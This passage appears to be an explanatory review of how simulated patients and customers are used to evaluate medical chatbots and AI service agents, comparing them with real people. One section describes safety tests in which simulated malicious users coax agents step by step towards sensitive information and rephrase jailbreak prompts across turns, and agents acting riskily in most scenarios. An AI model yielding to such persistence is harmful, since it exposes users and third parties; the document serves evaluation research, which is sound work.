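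The team then simulated 5,000 days. For each day, the program drew a number of new admissions, 9.4 on average, and picked that many patients at random from the 178. The team measured benefit in healthcare spending. They assumed, based on an earlier randomised trial, that a suitable patient would cost about $28,600 over six months with the conversation and $37,100 without it. In the best case, every suitable patient the model flagged would have the conversation.

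The hospital would get just under half of the best-case benefit if it had time for only one conversation a day, and nearly all of it with time for five, since few days had four or more suitable patients. Early discharge would also reduce the benefit, because most stays lasted three days or less and a conversation might have to wait until relatives could come. If arranging a conversation took four days on average, the benefit would fall to 62.5 per cent of the best case.

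Jung and colleagues also combined the obstacles, keeping the model's accuracy the same throughout. With three conversations a day, an average of two days to complete each and 10 per cent of patients ruled out for non-medical reasons, the hospital would get about 65 per cent of the best-case benefit. A clinic that reached half of the missed patients after discharge would raise this to 76 per cent. At every staffing level they tried, adding such a clinic helped more than adding time for one more conversation a day in the hospital.

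These results are probably optimistic about staffing, because conversations with wrongly flagged patients cost money but did not count towards the daily limit. The researchers also had no real programme to compare with the simulation. They acknowledge that spending is a poor measure of whether patients get the care they want.

Stanford researchers later built APLUS, a software library for simulations of this kind. APLUS's *Tutorial (PAD)* uses it to compare three models that screen for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs. In the example settings, a doctor reads 80 per cent of alerts and orders a test after 95 per cent of those, and 80 per cent of patients referred to a specialist try to book an appointment. As a result, only 61 per cent of correctly flagged patients who need the specialist join the waiting list. The clinic has about 245 visits a week, and the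 specialist has six appointments. Patients who wait 30 days give up and go untreated. Users can change any of these numbers to see which step holds up the most patients.

### Equal accuracy, different timing

When a prediction becomes available can matter as much as its accuracy. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) uses records of 19,331 surgical admissions at a Los Angeles hospital, 969 of which led to an emergency readmission within 30 days. Each working day in the simulation, a member of staff sees the eight patients with the highest predicted risk among those available, to try to prevent readmission. The table gives the number of patients seen who were later readmitted.

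| Prediction method | AUROC | Staffed on Mondays | Staffed Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL score | 0.72 | 86 | 437 |
| LACE score | 0.74 | 91 | 456 |
| New model without laboratory results | 0.73 | 155 | 502 |
| New model with laboratory results | 0.85 | 258 | 672 |

The first three methods are about equally accurate. But HOSPITAL and LACE, two existing scoring rules, work only on the day a patient goes home, so a Monday-only service misses everyone who leaves on any other day. The new models give a prediction earlier in the stay. The one without laboratory results gives it as soon as surgery is over, and the one with them gives it a day after surgery. Their advantage shrinks when somebody is on duty every weekday. Staffing all five days also brings diminishing returns. With the most accurate model, staff see almost five times as many patients but find 2.6 times as many future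 readmissions.

Mišić and colleagues assumed that seeing a patient would prevent one readmission in ten, so the simulation does not establish how many readmissions the service would prevent.

### A prediction compared with a real hospital

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared a simulation's predictions with report times before and after a hospital installed an AI tool. The tool looks for blood clots in the lungs on chest scans and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologists' queue. The researchers, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the University of Chicago, used the FDA team's queue simulation, QuCAD.

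| Period | Predicted saving per patient with a clot | Observed saving |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 29.6 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 2.1 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

In the simulation, the AI is equally accurate by day and by night, so the difference in time saved comes from the queue. A new examination arrived about every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. At the average reading speed, this would keep three radiologists busy about 95 per cent of the time in working hours and 65 per cent otherwise. Moving a scan to the front of the queue saves little time when few others are waiting. This may explain why, in earlier studies of such tools, some hospitals reported large savings and others none.

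The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The predictions above assume three radiologists, but the hospital's data did not show how many were available, and staff said there were usually three or four. With four, QuCAD would have predicted almost no saving during working hours. The observed saving outside working hours is also very uncertain, and the true effect could be anything from an 11-minute delay to a 17-minute saving. The researchers had to discard almost a third of the scans because the recorded times implied that a radiologist had finished the report before the scan ended. They also made the comparison after the hospital had adopted the tool, so it did not test a forecast made in advance.

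An extension of QuCAD covers several AI tools that share one queue. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) finds that faster reports for some patients can mean delays for others, but nobody has yet confirmed this with hospital data.

### How common these simulations are

Dorosan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, searched eight databases in May 2023. They found 886 studies on the development or evaluation of decision-support tools for clinicians, but only 21 studies that met their criteria for simulating the care around such a tool. Fifteen of these were from the United States, and none were from low- or middle-income countries, where shortages of staff and equipment make such simulations especially relevant.

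Six of the 21 studies reported using discrete-event simulation, and the reviewers classed five more as doing so. Another four used state-transition models, in which patients move between conditions such as "healthy" and "ill" with set probabilities. Nineteen studies measured outcomes for patients, ten measured processes such as waiting times, and six measured costs. None measured effects on staff, such as burnout, although five included staff characteristics among their inputs.

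Dorosan and colleagues did not assess the studies' quality or count how many had validated their simulations. The best available figures come from *Hybrid modelling using simulation and machine learning in healthcare* (Ahmadi, Fakhimi and Magnusson, 2026), which covers a broader group of 90 healthcare studies that combine simulation with machine learning, including models of epidemics. Of these, 37 reported validation, 3 verification and 11 both. The three groups appear to be separate, which would leave 39 studies that reported neither. Many papers mentioned validation only briefly, and just two of the simulations had reached real use or field testing.

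Validation can also show little if researchers test a simulation against the same data they used to build it. The simulation in *Evaluating the Resilience of ICU Nurse Staffing Standard Operating Procedures* reproduces the statistics of its source hospital, but the paper explains that this confirms only that the program works as intended. It advises other hospitals to treat the results as a guide to the direction of effects rather than as predictions for their own wards.

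### Staff who follow every rule

These simulations work well for finding bottlenecks and comparing options, such as two staffing plans or ten alert thresholds. Even if a simulation makes every option look slightly too good, the one that scores best may still be the right choice.

That reasoning fails when the options change how people behave. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff who faced many false alarms began to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled real deterioration, and sometimes switched them off. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* reports interviews with 14 people who worked in a heart and lung intensive care unit. All 14 talked about alarm fatigue, and one estimated that 85 per cent of the alarms were false.

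A simulated nurse checks the five-hundredth false alert as promptly as the first unless the simulation includes a rule for fatigue. The simulated doctors in APLUS ignore some alerts at random and at a fixed rate, however many false ones they have seen. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, an economic model of alerts in intensive care, acknowledges alert fatigue but does not separately count the work that each false alert creates.

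Leaving out fatigue could make the simulation of the invented hospital underestimate the benefit of a higher threshold. With 19 false alerts out of 27 at the lower threshold, tired staff might check only 8 alerts instead of 12, and so reach about 2.4 deteriorating patients instead of 3.6. At the higher threshold, about half of the alerts are true, so staff might keep answering them all and reach 6. Raising the threshold would then let staff reach 3.6 more patients, but a simulation with tireless staff would show a gain of only 2.4. To include fatigue, the programmer would need to know how quickly attention declines, which requires observing real staff.

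Workarounds cause a similar problem. The NewYork-Presbyterian model assumes that the physician assistant sees patients in order of arrival, but *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* notes that in practice the assistant may put patients already under treatment first. A programmer can add a habit like this to the model once someone has noticed it.

Recent work has made the simulated patients more responsive. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026), a neural network generates each patient's course based partly on the care the simulated staff have delivered. The nurses and doctors still work through a shared queue by a fixed rule, either in order of arrival or with the most acute first.

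## Simulated patients compared with people seeking medical advice

Simulated patients can predict how well a chatbot will serve the public only if they make roughly the same mistakes as real people. The Madrid researchers, who had GPT-4o play patients for family doctors, did not compare it with real patients. Their doctors could also ask for any missing fact, whereas someone typing symptoms into a chatbot at home must decide what to mention. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32 per cent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

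In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with people and then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the people. The study therefore allows a direct comparison between simulated patients and human participants.

### Ten scenarios, with and without a chatbot

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that someone might face at home, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario included more about the patient's life and medical history than the case required, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each text until they agreed which of five options was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did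 not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant did up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 answers per group. In each answer, the participant chose a course of action and named the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

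They also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

### Where the right answer was lost

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant gives one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
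| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the models did much worse, and no better than the control group, who did without them. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that just under half of the control group named one. All four groups chose the right course of action about equally often, and participants tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

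Part of the explanation is that participants told the chatbots too little. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only some of the information needed, and in 9 of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. The participants had all the facts in writing but did not know which ones a doctor would want.

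Doctors are trained to draw out such facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), which builds on the Oxford result, cites an older study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis. A benchmark question resembles the notes a doctor has after taking a history, so it doesn't test the ability to gather that information.

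The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a participant in Britain an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

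Participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when the chatbot had mentioned it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Part of this loss arises because anyone who shortens a list may drop the right item, but the small improvement in accuracy also suggests that the conversations gave people little help in telling good suggestions from bad ones. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average.

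*CARE-Bench* describes chatbot replies that could cause this kind of confusion by combining self-care tips, emergency warnings and further questions in one long answer. Everything in such a reply may be medically relevant, but the reader still can't tell what to do next.

Some participants asked leading questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they got. One justified a decision by writing that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Others handled mistakes well, including a participant with the kidney stone scenario who reached the right conclusion after correcting Llama 3's misreading of the symptoms.

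A benchmark did not reveal these problems. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models scored higher than the people using them in 56 of 60 comparisons, and their scores were largely unrelated to the users' scores. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the matching scenario right.

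### Three hundred simulated patients

For the simulation, the researchers had GPT-4o play the participants, with instructions adapted from an earlier medical simulation. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. Each simulated patient received a scenario and the same two questions, consulted one of the three chatbots and then gave its answers. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario ten times.

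| Average success rate | Model alone | Simulated patient with chatbot | Person with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

Having to go through a simulated patient lowered the success rate for identifying conditions by 34 percentage points, a little over half the drop seen with people. The success rate for choosing a course of action did not drop in the simulation.

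These averages could have led a developer to the wrong decision about a launch. The simulated patients did better than the control group at both identifying conditions and choosing a course of action, so a developer comparing them would have concluded that the chatbots helped. With real users, the chatbots made no detectable difference to the choice of action and made people worse at identifying conditions.

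The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. If ten people each had an even chance of choosing correctly, all ten would get the same result only about once in 500 tries. For this question, the 300 conversations therefore gave little more information than 30 would have, one for each combination.

A simulation with the wrong average success rate could still be useful if it identified the scenarios in which people would struggle most. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line for each chatbot, relating the human success rates to the simulated ones across the ten scenarios. A slope, or regression coefficient, of 1 means that when the simulated rate is 10 percentage points higher, the human rate is also 10 points higher on average, while a slope of 0 means that the simulated rate does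 not help predict the human one.

| Chatbot | Slope for course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The figure after each ± is the margin of uncertainty. For GPT-4o and the course of action, the true slope is plausibly between 0.08 and 0.58, so there was probably some relationship. The range for Llama 3 just reaches zero, and the range for Command R+ extends well below it. The slopes for conditions are all close to zero or negative. But each line is based on only ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship is still possible for Command R+, whose range is −0.52 to 0.50.

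A prediction with a low slope can still be useful. Since nearly all the simulated scores for the course of action were 0 or 100 per cent, a slope of 0.33 means roughly that people did 33 points better in the scenarios that the simulated patients got right. A simulation could put every scenario in the correct order and still have a slope well below 1, because human scores are less extreme. The GPT-4o result might therefore help a developer choose which scenarios to examine first, but it would not help estimate how many people would go wrong. The results for conditions help with neither task.

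These simulated patients failed to predict the human results, and a developer who relied on them would have been too optimistic. Bean and colleagues recommend moving away from benchmarks and simulations towards systematic testing with diverse, real users. Their evidence is a good reason to test with people before a launch, but it does not rule out better simulated patients, because they tried only one model with one set of instructions in ten scenarios. They also added the simulation after registering their plan for the human study, to help understand its results.

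### People who were also playing a part

The human participants weren't ill either. They read a scenario about a headache and received £2.25 for taking part. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and acknowledge that these leave out the urgency and stress of a real emergency.

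The simulated patients were given the same scenarios as the participants and still failed to predict what the participants would do, so this objection does not explain their failure. The objection does limit what the experiment can show about the public, because the participants were themselves standing in for patients.

A much larger study from Google suggests that people with real symptoms also tell chatbots too little. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app and randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot. In the basic version, the user led the conversation, while the other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. The researchers compared these lists with the diagnoses participants reported receiving from a clinician. The interviewing versions were about 28 per cent more accurate on average than the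 basic one, and included the right diagnosis among their top five in roughly three-quarters of cases. It made no significant difference whether the questions came from a standard medical interview or the model chose its own.

Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses but did not ask what users concluded from it. In the Oxford study, chatbots mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. A better interview would put the right diagnosis on the list more often, but users would still have to decide which of five possibilities to act on.

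### Chatbots that ask more questions

The three models in the Oxford study date from 2024 and are far behind those now in use, which have more medical knowledge. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports scores of up to 97.4 per cent on licensing exam questions. But the older models already named a relevant condition almost every time they were given the full scenario, so more knowledge can do little to help at the step where people's results fell most.

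Changes in how chatbots hold a conversation are more likely to matter. When the study came out, OpenAI replied that its current models were about six times more likely than the earlier version to ask a follow-up question, according to a comment on gutsandgrowth's medical blog post *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows* (2026). People seem to like such questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people with health questions of their own preferred a Google chatbot that asked for context over the model it was built on. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested structured chatbots that help people prepare for a medical appointment, in a trial offered to 5,960 US adults. Users of these chatbots felt prepared more often than users of one with minimal instructions, and clinicians rated their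 conversations as more comprehensive.

However, people who feel prepared may still choose the wrong care. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that clarifying questions can make users feel better understood, and so more willing to accept an answer that still has problems. A chatbot that asks better questions could therefore pick up more symptoms but also persuade more people when it is wrong. Only a test of users' final decisions would show which effect is larger.

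Newer products can also misjudge urgency even when users do not contribute to the error. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the emergencies they presented (NDTV, 2026).

The gap between a model alone and a model with a user probably depends on the user. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model got 77.5 per cent of diagnoses right and those without got 32.4 per cent. The model may have helped them so much because medical students know what a diagnosis looks like and which findings to pass on. Novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) fell between these students and the Oxford participants.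 With language models they did better than a control group at biology tasks, but on many benchmarks they did worse than the models alone.

None of these later studies repeats the Oxford comparison by testing a newer chatbot with both people and simulated patients on the same scenarios. It is therefore uncertain how large the human gap is for today's chatbots and how well today's models can predict it.

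### Better-built simulated patients

The instructions barred GPT-4o, as the simulated patient, from using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms, but did not require it to forget things, misjudge what was important or lose patience. GPT-4o also still had the medical knowledge it learned in training, which may have helped it choose which symptoms to mention and which of the chatbot's suggestions to accept.

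*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies oversharing and a lack of variety as the most common problems with simulated patients, and describes attempts to fix them. In a design by Schlager and colleagues, each simulated patient has a personality and a hidden state that controls how cooperative it is, and reveals some facts only after repeated or pointed questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses a more controlled method, with four conversations written by doctors. They begin with incomplete, misspelled messages that play down the problem, and reveal the danger over later turns. Such scripts test whether a chatbot asks the right questions, but don't show how many real patients would write that way.

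Researchers have mostly checked whether these simulated patients follow their instructions, which engineers call verification. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tests a chatbot that helps people choose an antidepressant, using patients that each have an assigned medical history, language style and pattern of behaviour. A language model acting as judge found that 96.6 per cent of the 8,210 medical details the patients expressed matched their assigned histories. The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The Oxford patients were also instructed to stick to the facts they were given and might have passed a similar check, but their behaviour did not predict what people did.

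Comparisons have found persistent differences between simulated patients and people. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared simulated patients who had breathing problems with human actors playing such patients. The models reproduced the medical content well, but most of them kept more closely than the actors to whatever the clinician had just said, which makes a chatbot's job easier. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that psychiatric patients played by 17 models gave answers that varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score on a questionnaire. Larger models and more detailed instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it, so the uniformity in the Oxford simulation was probably not due only to GPT-4o or a short prompt.

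Training simulated users on real conversations looks more promising. *ChatBench* (2025) collected conversations in which people used AI systems to answer questions, then trained a simulated user on the conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. Before this training, the simulated user rarely reproduced human mistakes and greatly overestimated how often people would get the right answer, much like the simulated patients in the Oxford study. Afterwards, its results were closer to those of real users, and it predicted them better than the AI's scores without a user did. But the test used the same AI systems and questions from the same study, so it does not show whether the simulated user could predict results for a new chatbot or for people worried about chest pain.

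The Oxford team has published its 1,800 conversations between people and chatbots, which could be used to train simulated patients. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) has already reused some of them to rate the chatbots' communication skills. A simulated patient trained on some of the scenarios could be tested on the rest, and then on a chatbot that nobody in the original study had used. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which uses language models to predict how people respond in trials of vaccination campaigns, calls for researchers to register the simulated results before the human trial begins. The same rule would suit simulated patients, because it would stop researchers from adjusting them to match known results.

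Simulated patients can help find faults before launch. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test medical chatbots that advise people in Kenya, South Africa and India on how urgently they need care. It based the simulated patients on real conversations in each country, and local teams checked the patients. The real conversations were still longer and more varied than the simulated ones, and the paper concludes that the chatbots need live monitoring after launch.

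## Simulated customers compared with people

The simulated patients in the Oxford study poorly predicted how people would use a medical chatbot. Developers also use simulated users to test AI agents that act for customers, for example by changing a flight or returning a purchase. These tests have a clearer measure of success because a program can check whether the agent made the right change to the company's records. In 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one such test with people playing the customers and compared them with 31 simulated customers.

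### How a simulated conversation runs

The test, τ-bench (tau-bench), has 165 tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer with assigned details and a goal, such as exchanging a luggage set for the same one in red. The AI agent has the company's policies and tools for searching and changing its database, but it has to learn the customer's goal by talking to them.

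The two models then take turns writing messages. The agent might ask for a name and postcode, look up the order, and ask for confirmation before changing it. When the conversation ends, a scoring program compares the database with the state it should be in. The agent passes if the two match and its messages included every fact the customer asked for.

Testers can give simulated users personas, with traits such as age, occupation and temperament, so that different users pursue the same goal in different ways. They can also have a language model make up the tools' replies, which is quicker than building a working imitation of a tool such as a traffic control system.

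### Users with good and bad intentions

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests the safety of AI agents using hidden goals, personas and made-up tool replies. It includes 132 scenarios in seven areas, including healthcare, finance and law. In one, smoke appears in the kitchen of a smart home, and the user tries to convince the agent running the house that there is no fire. Some of the simulated users mean harm, while others have honest aims but may cause trouble by giving vague instructions.

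The team tested agents built on 12 language models, each with five different users per scenario. GPT-4o played the users, wrote the tools' replies and graded the results. It graded them against a checklist of good and bad outcomes for each scenario and four general categories of risk, including offensive content and breaches of privacy or other rights. A conversation counted as risky if the agent failed in any respect.

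Agents behaved riskily in 62 per cent of the simulations. Rates for individual models ranged from 49 to 71 per cent. In separate tests of two reasoning models, the rate was 47 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and 35 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. All these models are now old. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult scenarios, so the figures are not estimates of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

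The user's intentions made a large difference when the agent had tools. Most agents did worse with malicious users, who could start with an innocent question and work towards sensitive information. Well-meaning users sometimes prevented harm by supplying a missing detail when the agent asked for it. A test that gives the agent one vague instruction and no user to ask for details would miss both effects.

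To measure what single-turn tests miss, the researchers ran 39 scenarios both as a single message and as a full conversation, using an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo without tools. The scenarios were based on three published collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. For two collections, the agent was riskier in conversation, up to three times as risky in one case. The third, WildTeaming, showed no such increase.

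WildTeaming came out after GPT-4 Turbo, but the model may already have had safety training on the other two, so it could have learned to refuse their prompts without learning to resist a user who rephrases them and keeps trying. If so, a single-turn test becomes less informative once developers have trained on it.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues checked 100 conversations by hand and found the simulated users believable in 92 per cent and the tool replies free of critical errors in 94 per cent. They did not compare the simulated users' behaviour with that of real people, and they warn against fully replacing human testers with simulated users.

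### People in the customer's place

The Carnegie Mellon study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared simulated customers with people in customer service tasks. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in τ-bench. Three people did each of the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Afterwards, the participants rated the agent on whether it had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again.

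The 31 simulated customers did the same tasks with the same agent, which was built on GPT-5.2. Four used models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour, and the rest used general-purpose models.

To summarise how closely each simulated customer resembled the people, the researchers created the User-Sim Index. It is the average of six scores out of 100:

- *Communication style*, such as politeness and message length.
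- *Information*, including how much the customer reveals at the start.
- *Clarification*, such as expressing doubt or asking what the agent means.
- *Reaction to errors*, such as showing annoyance or proposing another approach.
- *Outcomes*, which compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and human customers on tasks of similar difficulty.
- *Ratings*, which compares the scores that simulated and human customers give the agent.

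The first four scores are averages of simpler measures, each compared using a formula called the Dice coefficient. For example, 49.0 per cent of messages from GPT-4o, as a simulated customer, contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3 per cent of people's messages. The formula doubles the smaller figure and divides by the sum of the two:

2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 0.476, or about 48 out of 100.

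A simulated customer who was polite in only 4.8 per cent of messages would get the same score, so the score does not show the direction of the error. The score also compares averages, so a simulator could score 100 for politeness even if all its customers were equally polite, although real customers vary.

The outcomes score is based on the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers across five bands of task difficulty. A gap of 10 percentage points gives a score of 90. The table compares the scores of two simulated customers with those the researchers got by comparing groups of people with one another.

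| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the small, older GPT-4o mini scored 72.1. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) also found that GPT-5 was not much more convincing as a user than a basic model with 8 billion parameters. Developers train these models to be helpful assistants, which may prepare them poorly to play an impatient customer.

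A simulated customer can sound unlike a person and still give a reasonable estimate of the agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index was only 60.3, but its outcomes score matched the people's. The index is therefore a poor basis for choosing a simulator if the developer mainly wants to know how often the agent will succeed.

### An easier customer

Most of the general-purpose models played customers who were easier to serve than people. How much they told the agent probably mattered more than their politeness, though politeness was the most obvious difference. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person gave a name and postcode with no other words, later answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked about the order, and sent eight messages in all. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, explained at once that it did not have the order number, and finished in three messages.

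Only 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's. An agent that always receives complete answers gets little practice at working out what a customer means.

The simulated customers also worked around the agent's mistakes more readily than people did. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, the person twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to another one. GPT-4o proposed an alternative in 19.1 per cent of its messages, compared with 8.4 per cent for people. These figures cover the whole conversation, so they do not measure how often the customer was responding to a mistake.

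Simulated users also tend to ask for everything at once outside customer service. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people and simulated users asked chatbots for help with travel, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. The simulated users more often requested a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts, while people tended to work step by step.

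In the Carnegie Mellon study, the agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with customers simulated by most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with those simulated by the four specialised models, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role instructions.

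Some of the gap may come from people making mistakes in an assigned role. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The user alone caused 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40.0 per cent of those with simulated users. A participant may overlook one of several requests on an instruction sheet, whereas somebody returning their own air purifier is unlikely to forget what they want. The success rate with real customers could therefore be higher than 63.6 per cent, although they may be less patient than paid participants.

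### When the score and the customer disagree

The human customers often disagreed with the scoring program about whether the agent had succeeded. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, the customers judged 70.6 per cent successful. Of those it marked as successes, they judged 33 per cent unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the automatic score does not capture the customer's experience. For example, a solution that the customer would have accepted can fail. An agent that completes a request also gets the same pass as one that correctly explains why company policy forbids it. Earlier audits had also found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring rules.

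The customers' judgement could also be wrong, because they could not inspect the final database. If an agent confirmed a refund to the wrong card, the customer would leave satisfied, but the program would correctly mark the task as a failure. A developer needs both the program's check that the company's records are correct and the customers' judgement of whether they would want to use the agent again.

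Simulated customers' opinions of the agent also differed from people's. Customers simulated by GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55 per cent of the length of the scale, and were more willing to use it again. However, they were slightly less likely than people to say that the agent had completed the task.

### Which customers the simulation resembles

An average can hide large differences between groups of users. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, mostly about 40 per group, to try 18 of the shopping tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. They chose tasks of varied difficulty on which the agent succeeded half the time on average with simulated users. The last column of the table shows the gap between success rates with simulated users and with people, averaged across six levels of difficulty.

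| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
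| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often chose the right action but got its details wrong. All participants in that group were Black and all in the other were White, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest African American group also had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

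A company that tested its agent only with simulated users would get a single success rate, which would not show that some customers might be much worse off. The rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

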